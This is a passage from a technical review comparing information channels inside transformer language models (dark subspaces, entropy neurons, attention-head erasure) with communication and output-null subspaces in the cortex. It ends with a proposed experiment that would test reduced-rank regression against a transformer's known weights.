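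Cancedda traced most of this damage to the first token. The layer-3 block writes a very large vector there, almost entirely in the dark subspace, and later heads use the token as an attention sink. To test whether the dark signals at other tokens also mattered, Cancedda swapped these signals between texts, which leaves the first token unchanged because it is the same in every text. Under this swap, the dark directions no longer had an outsized effect on the loss. Cancedda concluded that their main function is to support attention sinks.

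More recent experiments suggest that dark signals at other tokens matter too. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) swapped these signals in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while leaving the first token alone. Swapping them across four consecutive early or middle layers nearly eliminated Qwen's ability to copy the first half of random sequences that repeat halfway through. Copying stayed largely intact when they made the same swap in a control subspace from the middle of the unembedding's spectrum, chosen to damage predictions on ordinary text equally.

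They also tested questions that came with a passage containing a false answer. After they shuffled the dark signals between tokens in layers 20 to 23, the share of questions on which Qwen preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22%, compared with 81% for the control. On yes-or-no questions that relied on the model's own knowledge, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. On the passage questions, Llama's share fell less, from 83% to 65%. These results needn't contradict Cancedda's, because the dark swaps also barely worsened predictions on ordinary text in most layers. Average loss can miss a signal that matters mainly when the model has to use its context. The experiments show that a direction the readout barely picks up can still work as a channel inside the model, but they don't identify the heads that read these signals.

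*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with one-word answers, the part of the stream most closely tied to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions. The remaining thousands of dimensions were only weakly aligned with the readout, yet disturbing them disrupted the models' generated text. Since they make up nearly the whole stream, this result doesn't show that every direction among them matters.

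### Acting through normalization

Some neurons in the last layer write to directions that the unembedding barely reads, and no attention heads come after them to read those directions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons can still affect the output. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding's 768 singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. Six neurons with unusually large output weights write almost exclusively to these directions.

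Some neurons are called entropy neurons because they change how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalization divides everything else in the stream by a larger number. Suppose two candidate words have logits of 4 and 2, which makes the first about 7.4 times as likely as the second. If a neuron adds enough length to double the divisor, the logits become 2 and 1, and the first word is only about 2.7 times as likely. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

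To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the effect twice, once with normalization working as usual and once with its divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor did not significantly change the effect for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA-2 7B. They also found that induction heads influence entropy neurons, which reduce the model's confidence when it is continuing repeated text. A head can therefore affect the output through a neuron that writes to a direction the readout barely reads.

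Some directions in this part of the stream may do very little. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identified several that lie mostly in the subspace that the unembedding reads weakly. Removing some of them changed the spread of the predictions far more than removing random directions did, while removing others had a negligible effect on it. Those others are better candidates for unread directions, although they could still affect something other than the spread.

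The readout can also depend on directions with small singular values. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested the bottom 5% of directions in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu replaced the final stream's component in these directions with its average over other texts and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

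This is possible because singular values weight every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction usually depends on a few plausible ones. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are equally likely. Raising the logit of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 makes "cup" 7.4 times as likely as "glass", even though no other logit changes. Xu found that the leading candidates differ unusually strongly along the smallest singular directions. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the excess loss. Xu held the normalization's divisor fixed, so this effect is separate from that of entropy neurons.

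The two findings are compatible. If a singular value is close enough to zero, as for the last dozen directions in GPT-2 small, even a large difference between candidates can't produce much direct effect. But the bottom 5% of directions in Xu's models have small but nonzero singular values, so it would be wrong to treat that whole subspace as unread by the readout.

### Reading a signal in order to remove it

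Later heads read some signals and then erase them, which is the opposite of leaving them unread. Researchers found a clear case in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer, where head 0.2 writes a signal to the residual stream that layer 2 mostly removes. They projected the stream onto the head's output across 300 texts, and the result stayed close to 1 through layer 1 and fell close to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those heads write in the opposite direction and together cancel about 90% of the signal.

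To check that these heads were responding to head 0.2, the researchers subtracted its output from the input to the layer-2 heads' value matrices but left it in the residual stream. Most of the erasure stopped. The six heads therefore depend on reading head 0.2's output to cancel it, which is value composition with a negative sign. By contrast, a massive activation would persist if later layers read it too weakly to correct it.

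Erasure can mislead researchers who measure a head's effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding. By this method, head 0.2 seemed to favour the right word in sentences such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model predicts "bottom". But its apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers gave the head unrelated text, so it couldn't have depended on the sentence's meaning. Most of that output never reaches the readout because the layer-2 heads remove it first.

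The composition score can't distinguish erasure from other communication either. It uses the size of the matrix product and discards the sign, so a head that cancels a signal can score as highly as one that passes it on. To tell them apart, researchers have to check whether the later head writes the signal back along the same direction with the opposite sign.

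## What are communication subspaces and output-null subspaces in cortex?

Neuroscientists have also found brain areas that respond to only some of the signals from other areas. If an experiment records *n* neurons, their firing rates at any moment form a vector of *n* numbers, and an activity pattern is a direction in *n*-dimensional space. A communication subspace contains the few patterns in one area that predict activity in another. An output-null subspace contains the patterns that a target, such as a muscle, doesn't respond to. Patterns it does respond to are called output-potent.

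### Recording two visual areas at once

The best-known evidence for communication subspaces comes from *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace* (Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and V2, which gets most of its input from V1. Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), describes the experiment in detail.

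Three anaesthetized macaques were shown moving stripes at eight orientations, with each orientation shown 400 times. A grid of 96 electrodes recorded neurons in V1, while other electrodes, lowered through V1 and the white matter below it, recorded neurons in the input layers of V2. The five recording sessions gave 40 data sets, one for each orientation in each session.

Two areas that respond to the same stripes will have correlated activity even if no signal passes between them. To remove this effect, the researchers counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond bins and subtracted its average response to that stimulus at that point in the trial, leaving only the trial-to-trial fluctuations. When they shuffled the trials, V1 activity no longer predicted V2 activity at all, so the predictions depended on the two areas' activity in the same trial.

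A low-dimensional link between V1 and V2 would mean little if V1 neurons were linked to each other in the same way, so the researchers set aside some V1 neurons as a second target for comparison. They matched these to the V2 neurons in number (15 to 31) and firing rate, then used the remaining 64 to 135 V1 neurons to predict both targets. They repeated this with 25 random selections.

The V1 source population predicted both targets about equally well, explaining 15.2% of the variance in V2 and 12.9% in the V1 target. A single V1 neuron explained little more than 1% of either. Simulations suggest that percentages this low are reasonable. If 1,000 neurons fully determined the target's activity and a researcher recorded 100 of them, a linear prediction would explain only 19% of the variance. With 5,000 inputs, it would explain 11%.

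### Reduced-rank regression

To count the dimensions of each link, Semedo and colleagues used reduced-rank regression, which the tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) calls the most popular method for estimating communication subspaces. It models the target's activity as

Y = XB + E, with rank(B) = *m*

X holds the source neurons' activity and Y the target neurons' activity, with one row per time bin. B holds the regression weights, and E is the part of Y that the model doesn't predict. In ordinary regression, each target neuron has its own column of weights, which is a direction in the source's activity space. Limiting the rank of B to *m* forces all these directions into one *m*-dimensional subspace.

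The best such matrix has a simple formula, which *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* gives as

B = B₀ΓΓᵀ

Here B₀ is the ordinary regression solution. The columns of Γ are the *m* patterns across the target neurons along which the ordinary predictions, XB₀, vary most, and the method keeps only the part of the predictions that lies along these patterns. The columns of B₀Γ are the corresponding directions in the source, called predictive dimensions.

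For example, suppose the activity of two source neurons changes by *a* and *b*, and two target neurons respond with *a* − *b* and 2(*a* − *b*). A single predictive dimension, the difference *a* − *b*, is enough to predict both targets. If both source neurons rise by the same amount, neither target changes. Semedo calls a direction like this, which doesn't help predict the target, a private dimension.

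In real data, adding dimensions almost always improves the fit to the trials used to train the regression. Researchers therefore test the predictions on other trials and look for the smallest *m* that predicts those trials about as well as the full regression does.

### Fewer dimensions between areas than within one

Predicting V2 activity took only a few dimensions of the source activity, fewer than predicting the matched V1 target. The same source neurons predicted both targets about equally well, so neither the choice of source neurons nor a weaker link to V2 easily explains the difference. Semedo et al. also ruled out two other explanations: that V2 activity was itself lower-dimensional, and that the predictions captured only a few V2 neurons.

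The dimensions that predicted V2 weren't the ones along which V1 varied most, so summarizing V1 by its largest shared fluctuations, as principal component analysis does, would miss much of what predicts V2. Semedo and colleagues propose that this arrangement lets V1 route signals selectively. Activity along a private dimension could be useful within V1 or influence another area without affecting V2.

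The thesis reports similar results with naturalistic images, and between V1 and visual area V4 in awake monkeys. The predictive dimensions were estimated from fluctuations around the average response, but they also helped predict responses that included information about the stimulus. This matters because a subspace that carried only random fluctuations would be of little use for vision.

The comparison between the two targets is more reliable than the number of dimensions. A direction that carries a weak signal may not improve predictions enough to be distinguished from noise, and the subspace was hard to detect with few trials. A low count therefore means that a few dimensions account for most of what a linear model can predict from these neurons, but V2 may still respond to other patterns in V1.

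### Can common input look like communication?

The main doubt about the method is that reduced-rank regression finds correlations, which can arise without one area influencing the other. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, point out that two areas may be correlated because both receive input from a third, and that statistical methods can't distinguish this from direct influence, especially when many connected areas aren't recorded.

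Common input alone can make the interaction between two areas look low-dimensional. Suppose V1 and V2 are not connected, but a third area sends the same signal to every neuron in both. Regression would still find a one-dimensional "communication subspace" between them. The comparison with interactions within V1 doesn't rule this out, because neighbouring neurons may share many local inputs while distant ones share only a few widespread signals. We would then expect more dimensions within V1 than between V1 and V2, as Semedo and colleagues found.

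The term "communication subspace" can hide this problem. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* uses the more cautious name "interaction subspace" for the result of a regression between simultaneous activity in two areas. Such a regression also can't show the direction of signaling, since V2 sends signals back to V1.

*Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* analyses V1 and V2 recordings and argues that other areas can't strongly influence V2, because projections from the upper layers of V1 make up about 95% of its inputs. This makes direct communication more plausible, but it doesn't rule out common input. The number of connections doesn't measure their influence, and the common source could be inside V1. If unrecorded V1 neurons drive both the recorded V1 neurons and V2, the recorded neurons will predict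 V2 activity without influencing it.

Another reply uses timing. In a 2023 talk listed on World Wide's *communication subspace* page, Byron Yu, a co-author of the V1–V2 study, describes a method that uses time delays to separate signals travelling in opposite directions at the same time. Delays help determine which area leads, but a common signal that reaches V1 before V2 would also make V1 appear to lead.

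A more direct test is to identify the neurons that physically connect the areas. In *Dissecting the Contribution of Corticocortical Projections to Shared Cortical Variability*, Oude Lohuis et al. (2026) did this in awake mice. They injected a virus that labels neurons by where they project, then used a microscope to record activity in V1 and two higher visual areas. If shared activity reflects direct communication, V1 neurons that project to an area should predict its activity better than their unlabelled neighbours.

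They did, and so did the neurons that project back to V1. But most of the activity shared between areas was related to the animals' behaviour. Removing this part made predictions between areas worse overall but made the advantage of the projecting neurons clearer. The remaining shared signals also appeared in unlabelled neurons, though less strongly. These results come from a conference abstract, which doesn't give the size of these differences.

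This is good evidence for both sides of the dispute. Direct projections contribute to the shared activity, but a communication subspace estimated in an awake animal may mostly reflect what the animal is doing. It is less clear how far this applies to the original V1–V2 result. Anaesthetized monkeys don't move, which removes one source of shared signals, but anaesthesia can itself cause widespread fluctuations.

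### Silencing one area

Javadzadeh and Hofer silenced one area and measured how activity in another changed, instead of relying on correlations. They recorded V1 and LM, a higher visual area that is the mouse's counterpart of V2, while mice viewed striped patterns and licked a spout when they saw the rewarded one. To silence one of the two areas for 150 milliseconds, they used light to activate its inhibitory neurons. They started the silencing at eight times during the half-second stimulus, about 65 milliseconds apart.

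Silencing V1 reduced the firing of LM neurons by a median of 33%. Silencing LM significantly affected about 47% of V1 neurons in at least one time window, but some fired more and others less, so the median change was only 4%. Averaging over all V1 neurons would have hidden almost all of this influence, even though silencing LM made it harder to tell from V1's early activity which stimulus the mouse had seen.

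To describe the effect on a whole population, the researchers found the direction in the target's activity space that best separated trials with silencing from trials without it, which they call the communication direction. It changed during the stimulus, as each area affected different groups of neurons within 100 milliseconds. Many V1 neurons depended on LM only briefly. LM's influence on V1 changed even faster when the stimulus predicted a reward.

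Semedo's thesis had already reported signs of such changes in the monkey recordings. V1 tended to lead V2 early in the response to a stimulus, while V2 tended to lead later and when there was no stimulus. The V1 dimensions related to V2 also differed between stimulus-driven and spontaneous activity. The silencing experiment is stronger evidence that the influence itself changes, because it doesn't depend on correlations between the areas.

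However, the communication direction can change while the channel stays the same. Suppose V1 has two fixed connections to LM, one that excites neuron A and one that excites neuron B, and it uses the first early in the stimulus and the second later. Silencing V1 would reduce A's activity early and B's activity later, so the communication direction would turn by 90 degrees. The connections, and the two-dimensional subspace they can affect, would stay the same. The experiment shows that the effect of one area on another changes quickly, but the cause could be new routing or new signals along the same routes.

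It also doesn't measure the dimension of the channel, because the method finds one direction per time window by design. That direction lies in the target area, whereas the predictive dimensions in V1 lie in the source. Switching off all of V1 can't show which V1 patterns LM responds to. Some of the effect may also pass through other areas, since 150 milliseconds is long enough for signals to take indirect routes.

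### Low-dimensional communication from normalization

Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, propose that a communication subspace is narrow because of divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Another possible explanation is that few independent connections link the two areas.

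In a simple version, each neuron squares its input and divides the result by the sum of all the squares. Two neurons with inputs of 3 and 1 have responses of 0.9 and 0.1, so a threefold difference in input becomes a ninefold difference in response. Strongly driven neurons suppress weakly driven ones without silencing them.

Pal and colleagues built this kind of competition into a model of V1 and V2 with connections in both directions. They calculated how small random fluctuations spread through the circuit, then applied reduced-rank regression to the resulting correlations. As in the monkey recordings, predicting V2 activity from V1 activity took fewer dimensions than predicting the activity of other V1 neurons. The weakly driven neurons contributed little to the fluctuations the two areas shared, so fewer patterns linked the areas. Without normalization, the subspace had more dimensions.

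The model therefore suggests that a communication subspace can be narrow because of how activity spreads through a circuit, not only because of the number of independent connections. Pal and colleagues used a single set of parameters for these results and didn't fit it to the recordings, which makes the agreement more convincing than if they had. But the agreement is qualitative, and the model includes simplifications, such as using the same connection weights in both directions.

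The theory also makes testable predictions. Stronger feedback from V2 should make V1 and V2 more predictable from each other and V1 neurons less predictable from other V1 neurons, without changing the number of dimensions. The link between the two areas should be strongest and have the fewest dimensions at the frequencies where their activity is most synchronized.

Pal and colleagues define communication as the ability to predict one area's activity linearly from another's. In their model, V1 predicts V2 better when V2 sends stronger signals to V1, so a researcher who saw only the regression could easily mistake stronger feedback for stronger transmission from V1 to V2.

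### Preparing a movement without making it

Output-null subspaces were proposed to explain why an animal's muscles stay still while it plans a movement. Neurons in the motor cortex are already active during planning, and many of them are in areas that project to the spinal cord.

Kaufman and colleagues studied this in a 2014 experiment, which Lebedev's commentary *Cortical activity in the null space* (2017) summarizes. Monkeys saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it along a straight or curved path. During the wait, activity in the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex depended on the planned direction of the reach but didn't activate the muscles. The usual explanation had been that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity and stays below the threshold for moving. Kaufman and colleagues proposed instead that its effects on the muscles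 cancel out.

Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one neuron's rate rises by 1 and the other's falls by 1, the sum stays the same and the muscle doesn't move, so the direction (1, −1) is output-null. If both rates rise by 1, the sum rises by 2, so the direction (1, 1) is output-potent. Any change in the two rates is a combination of these directions. For example, a change of (3, 1) is (2, 2) plus (1, −1), and the muscle responds only to the (2, 2) part.

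If preparatory activity is a weak version of movement activity, it should point in the same direction but be smaller. If instead its effects cancel, it can be large but should lie mostly in output-null directions.

To find these directions in recordings, researchers fit a linear map from neural activity to muscle activity,

M = WN

where N holds the activity of the neurons, M that of the muscles, and W the fitted weights. A direction is output-null if W maps it to zero, and the output-potent directions are perpendicular to all of these. Researchers can then compare how much preparatory activity varies between planned reaches in the two subspaces. The raw ratio could be misleading if activity always varies more in the null subspace, so it helps to divide it by the same ratio during movement. If the preparatory variance is 6 in the null subspace and 1 in the potent one, and both are 3 during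 movement, the corrected ratio is 6. A ratio well above 1 means that preparation favours the null subspace.

Kaufman and colleagues found that the changes in motor cortex activity during preparation largely cancelled out in this way. They also found evidence of the same mechanism between two cortical areas, which could largely explain why preparatory activity is weaker in the primary motor cortex than in the premotor cortex. A direction is therefore output-null only with respect to a particular target. In the two-neuron example, an area that responded to the difference between the neurons would respond strongly to the pattern that leaves the muscle still.

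However, the estimate of W can be wrong if the two neurons always rise and fall together during movement, because the data then can't distinguish a muscle that responds to their sum from one that responds to twice the first neuron's rate. A regression that penalizes large weights would fit the sum and classify (1, −1) as output-null, even if that change would move the muscle. The muscles stay still during preparation, which supports the null explanation, but something outside the motor cortex could also be blocking its output.

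Later work disagrees about how general the mechanism is. Lebedev argues that the mechanism appears to contradict some earlier results. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) treats output-null activity as central to how motor cortex works, because patterns that don't directly drive the muscles can still be essential to the computation. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* extends the test to regions across the mouse brain, defining the movement directions from activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking.

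The clearest evidence against the null explanation comes from eye movements. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020) reports recordings from a part of the monkey's frontal cortex that helps the eyes follow a moving target. Preparatory changes in firing rate there predicted the later movement, which we wouldn't expect if the changes were confined to directions of activity that don't affect movement. Darlington and Lisberger propose that this area controls how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. If the command to the eyes is this strength multiplied by the target's speed, the command is zero while the target is still, however much the area's activity changes. The eyes can then stay still during preparation without any cancellation between neurons.

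## How closely do transformer channels match cortical ones?

Channels between attention heads are geometrically similar to communication subspaces in cortex in that the receiver responds to some of the sender's directions much more than to others. Almost any two systems linked by a matrix would share this property, so the resemblance is only interesting if it extends to other properties.

No published study seems to compare transformer channels with cortical ones directly, so the point-by-point comparison below is new. König and Negrello (2026) come closest in *The neuroscience of transformers*, where they propose that a small patch of cortex, called a hypercolumn, works like a transformer block. In their analogy, the hypercolumn's current activity corresponds to a token, feedback from other areas supplies the queries, neighbouring patches supply the keys, and sensory input supplies the values.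 Groups of neurons that share an input but receive different context would correspond to attention heads.

Their proposal doesn't cover output-null subspaces, but it predicts that the signals that determine what to select should have fewer dimensions than the content they route. In transformers, the piece counts that Bushnaq and colleagues report fit this prediction, but duplicate-token head 3.0 in GPT-2 small shows the opposite pattern, since it reads many directions and writes its signal along only two.

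Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, draw on motor cortex research, including the finding that preparatory activity lies in a null subspace. They treat the 64 updates to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B as steps in time. When they moved the stream to a different starting point, the early layers mostly pulled it back towards its usual one. They didn't test for null or potent subspaces.

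### Known weights and correlated activity

Researchers can calculate the virtual weights between two heads exactly, but in cortex they usually have to infer the connection from correlated activity. The weights include every direction that could carry a signal, even if no text ever uses it. A regression on recorded activity finds only directions along which the sender's activity varied during the experiment, and common input can distort the result.

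Simulated brain areas can connect the two approaches, because researchers know the connection weights and can record the activity. In *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, Thivierge and Pilzak (2022) simulated a sender and a receiver with 100 neurons each. They used the SVD to split the sender's activity into patterns, or modes, and calculated connection weights that would transmit some modes and block the rest. They varied the share of blocked, or null, modes from 1% to 100%, with 100 runs at each setting.

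The share of null modes had no systematic relationship with the average correlation between neurons in the two areas (rank correlation −0.09), the average connection weight (0.10) or the firing rates (−0.02). Two areas can therefore have similar average correlations whether most of the sender's patterns reach the receiver or only a few do. Connections did become sparser as the number of null modes increased.

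By the paper's formula, the connection matrix is a random matrix restricted to the modes that get through. Blocking half of the modes should therefore shrink the typical weight to about 71% of its original size, and blocking all of them sets every weight to zero. The average weight can stay flat as modes are blocked only if positive and negative weights cancel, so the result for the weights is less surprising than it seems.

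Composition scores for whole heads have a similar limitation, because two heads that strongly share one direction can have the same score as two heads that weakly share many.

Thivierge and Pilzak also analysed the V1–V2 recordings from the original communication-subspace study and found a larger null space between V1 and V2 than within V1. However, they fitted a separate regression to each trial. These regressions explained 96% of the variance in V2, compared with about 15% in the original study. Each stimulus lasted 1.28 seconds and they averaged activity over 100-millisecond windows, so a trial had only about 13 separate windows from which to estimate weights for 37 V1 neurons. A regression with so many more weights than windows can fit almost any data, so the 96% isn't evidence of a strong connection.

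### Where the low rank comes from

In GPT-2 small, the architecture limits each head to 64 dimensions. Similarly, the rank of the cortical regressions can't exceed the number of target neurons, which was 15 to 31 in the V1–V2 study. In both cases, the interesting question is why a channel uses fewer dimensions than it could.

The dimension counts also refer to different things. A communication subspace contains the patterns that best predict a target population's overall fluctuations. The one-dimensional inhibition channel in GPT-2 small carries a particular signal for a particular task, and the weights of the heads involved may support many other signals. A fair comparison would count dimensions over the same range of activity in both systems.

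*A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making* (Kleinman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied how a low-dimensional connection can arise through training. Monkeys judged whether a checkerboard was mostly red or green, then reached for the target of that colour. The targets swapped sides at random, so the colour alone didn't determine the direction of the reach. The researchers could decode the direction from recordings in the prefrontal cortex with 85% accuracy and the colour with 57%, where guessing would give 50%. In the premotor cortex, which is further downstream, the figures were 87% and 51%, so the colour could barely be decoded.

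They then used recurrent neural networks trained on the same task. Activity in a recurrent network feeds back into it over time, and each of these networks had three areas joined by sparse connections. The same pattern appeared, although they hadn't fitted the networks to the recordings. The researchers could decode colour with 93% accuracy from the first area but only 51% from the third.

To find where the colour signal was lost, Kleinman and colleagues applied the SVD to the weights from the first area to the second. They defined the potent space as the input directions with the *k* largest singular values, and the null space as the rest. On average over eight networks, the axis for reach direction lined up best with the strongest singular vector, while the axis for colour lined up about as well as a random vector would. Connections within the first area amplified the colour signal, so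 the loss must have happened mainly between areas.

A network can therefore filter out a signal without placing it in a null space. If an area has 100 dimensions and the next area responds strongly to only two of them, a random direction has on average 2% of its squared length in those two, the potent space. Training only has to align the useful signal with the strong directions. As in the V1–V2 recordings, the strong directions differed from the directions of greatest variance. The two strongest patterns of activity in the first area contained 97.7% of the variance of its excitatory neurons, while the two directions that the second area responded to most strongly contained 40.0%.

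In the composition scores Wang computed, many pairs of heads overlapped much less than randomly rotated heads would, so transformers seem to separate heads more than random alignment does. But those scores compare weights with weights, while Kleinman and colleagues compared weights with the axis of a task variable. To match their test, researchers could measure whether heads in GPT-2 small that don't need the duplicate signal read it at the random level or below it.

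In the recurrent networks, the useful signal lined up with the strongest singular vector, but in Pythia-160M the largest contributions to attention often came from components with small singular values. This may be because the recurrent networks had only one task, while a head in a language model may contribute to many.

Both fields need a cut-off between potent and null directions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues define these similarly for transformer matrices, but they set the cut-off by the share of the matrix's total squared strength to keep, not by a fixed number of directions. Either choice is somewhat arbitrary, especially for attention heads, whose singular values often fall off slowly.

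Kleinman and colleagues found that the colour signal disappeared most reliably when the connections between areas were sparse. Without constraints on these connections, the reach direction lined up less well with the strongest singular vectors. The low-dimensional channel thus came from both the architecture, which limited how much could pass, and training, which determined which signal got through, much as in attention heads.

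### Separate areas and a shared stream

V1 and V2 consist of different neurons, and V2 can respond to V1 only through the connections between them. A head's output, by contrast, is available to every later component, and Wang found that heads communicate across many layers. A signal that the next layer does not use may therefore still reach a head several layers later.

The shared stream also makes channels easier to measure. One head's output directions and another's input directions are in the same space, so researchers can calculate the angles between them. Activity patterns in V1 and V2 are lists of firing rates for different neurons, so researchers have to estimate a map from one area to the other before they can calculate a meaningful angle.

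*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) makes this measurement in small transformers with a 128-dimensional stream, trained on modular arithmetic. It compares 11-dimensional subspaces by the average cosine of the angles between them. The average was 0.92 between the subspace attention writes to and the one the feed-forward block reads from, and 0.89 between the subspace that block writes to and the one the unembedding reads from. It was 0.33 between the feed-forward block's own read and write subspaces. Random subspaces of this size would average at most about 0.29.

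Consecutive components can therefore use almost the same subspace. But the alignment between attention and the feed-forward block was about as high (0.84 to 0.95) in models that never learned to generalize, so a well-aligned channel doesn't show that a model has found a good solution to its task.

### What opens a channel

In a transformer, a head's OV matrix is fixed and its attention weights determine when it transmits information. Cortical wiring also changes little from moment to moment, so something else must determine which signals get through. Proposals include changes in neurons' gain (how strongly they respond to input), feedback from other areas, and the timing of activity.

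Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, show how feedback and gain could work together. They analysed recordings from rats that heard sounds differing in pitch and location, where only one of these features mattered at a time. The auditory cortex represented both features, but represented the relevant one along an extra direction. The prefrontal cortex represented only the relevant feature.

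The researchers then built a network with two areas, joined by one rank-one matrix in each direction. The prefrontal area stores the context and sends it to the auditory area. The context signal pushes one group of auditory neurons into a range where they respond only weakly to further input, so the other group determines which feature gets through. The same fixed connection can therefore carry pitch in one context and location in the other.

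Barbosa and colleagues also tested whether they could recover the channel from the network's activity. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the patterns in two areas that correlate most strongly. The analysis found two dimensions in each context. The leading patterns in the two contexts were perpendicular to each other, although the connections hadn't changed.

For example, suppose a connection reads the sum of two neurons' activity, so its direction is (1, 1). If the context silences the second neuron, only the first varies, and the analysis finds (1, 0). If the context silences the first neuron, the analysis finds (0, 1). The two estimated directions are perpendicular, and each is 45° from the connection's actual direction.

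Similarly, the different signals that a head in GPT-2 small reads on different prompts could be parts of one larger, fixed channel.

The researchers designed the network's connections by hand, so it shows only what is possible. But recordings from the rats support part of the mechanism. Of 130 neurons in the auditory cortex, 48 were less active before the sound when location mattered, and 36 were less active when pitch mattered. As an earlier, trained model had predicted, each group selected the relevant feature in its preferred context. The recordings don't show that the prefrontal cortex causes this.

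Attention is less flexible than gain in one way. A single attention weight scales a head's whole output from a token, so it can't change that output's direction, while changing the gain of individual neurons can. A transformer can get a similar effect by combining several heads that attend to different tokens.

Transformers also have no direct counterpart to cortical feedback. In a single pass, later layers can't change what earlier layers do. Information from a late layer can return to the first layer only through the text that the model generates. König and Negrello propose that feedback in cortex changes which queries and keys can interact. They also suggest that synchronized rhythms, which have no counterpart in a standard transformer, could briefly open a channel between compatible groups of neurons.

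### What happens to unread activity

Preparatory activity in motor cortex is thought to set the starting point for the movement that follows. It doesn't move the muscles itself, but it is useful because the same network later turns it into activity that reaches them.

*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* describes a related effect in decision-making. It fits a recurrent network to large-scale neural recordings and separates coding dimensions, which represent stimuli, choices and movements, from the residual dimensions perpendicular to them. The paper concludes that activity in the residual dimensions drives decisions because the network briefly amplifies it. However, a downstream area could still respond strongly to dimensions that don't represent task variables, so this isn't direct evidence about null activity, which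 the target area doesn't respond to.

Signals in a transformer can also become useful in later layers. Head 3.0 in GPT-2 small marks duplicate tokens in layer 3, and the inhibition heads read its signal in layers 7 and 8. The signal doesn't have to change direction in between, because the later heads have different weights. The closer cortical parallel is therefore a private V1 pattern that doesn't affect V2 but is read by another area, rather than motor preparation.

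Massive activations are a poorer match for preparatory activity in cortex, because there is no good evidence that they later turn into a different signal. They also take little computation to maintain, whereas cortical activity usually fades unless something sustains it.

The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified show that weakly read activity can have an immediate function, which resembles gain control more than preparation. Not all the weakly read directions in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* behave this way, so unread activity in transformers doesn't have a single function, and the same may be true in cortex.

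### A test that would put both on one scale

Researchers could analyse a transformer as if it were a brain, then check the result against its weights. A good place to start is the connection from inhibition head 8.6 to mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. For each token in a large sample, they would record the 64 numbers that head 8.6 multiplies by its output matrix, and the 64 numbers in head 9.9's query. They would then subtract the query's constant bias, undo the division in layer normalization, and centre both sets of numbers. This gives

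Y = XC + R

where X holds the sender's numbers and Y the receiver's, with one row per token. C is the 64 × 64 matrix of virtual weights between the heads, and R is what every other component contributes to the query. An ordinary regression of Y on X gives

B₀ = C + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀR

The second term is the error from common input. It is zero only if the rest of the stream is uncorrelated with what head 8.6 writes. Neuroscientists can't normally calculate this term, but in a transformer every part of it is known.

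The error could be large. If all four inhibition heads wrote the same signal with equal strength, a regression on head 8.6 alone would attribute all four contributions to that head. The estimated channel would have the right direction but be four times as strong as the real one.

The next step is to compare three subspaces. Each consists of the *m* strongest patterns across the receiver's 64 numbers.

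| Subspace | Calculated from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | C | What head 9.9 could receive from head 8.6 |
| Contribution | XC | What it receives on this text |
| Regression | XB₀ | What a neuroscientist would infer |

The difference between wiring and contribution shows how much the text narrows the channel, and the difference between contribution and regression shows how much common input distorts the estimate. Researchers should choose *m* on held-out text, as neuroscientists do on held-out trials. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* explains how to penalize large weights, which helps when samples are few. It also proposes measures of a channel's strength and of its alignment with the strongest patterns of activity.

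The angles between the subspaces would measure how well they match. Unrelated two-dimensional subspaces in 64 dimensions have an average squared cosine of about 3%, but uneven variance in the activity could produce much more overlap. The baseline should use random weights with the model's real activity, so that it has the same uneven variance.

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. First, researchers could use head 8.6 to predict the query of head 8.10. The two heads can't communicate because they are in the same layer, so any subspace the regression found would come entirely from common input. Second, they could replace head 8.6's contribution to the query with its contribution at a randomly chosen token. This would break its correlation with the rest of the stream, so with enough data the regression should recover the true weights. If it didn't, the method would contain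 a mistake.

If the regression matched the contribution, both had few dimensions, and the same-layer control found almost nothing, this would show that reduced-rank regression can identify a real channel. It would also show that the channel between these heads meets the standard neuroscientists use for a communication subspace. The cortical results would be more credible but still unconfirmed, because the brain has feedback connections and many unrecorded neurons.

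If the regression instead found a strong subspace between heads 8.6 and 8.10, or many directions that were missing from the contribution, common input would be a serious problem even with complete recordings. Neuroscientists would then have more reason to treat a communication subspace as shared activity until they had silenced one area or identified the neurons that connect the two.

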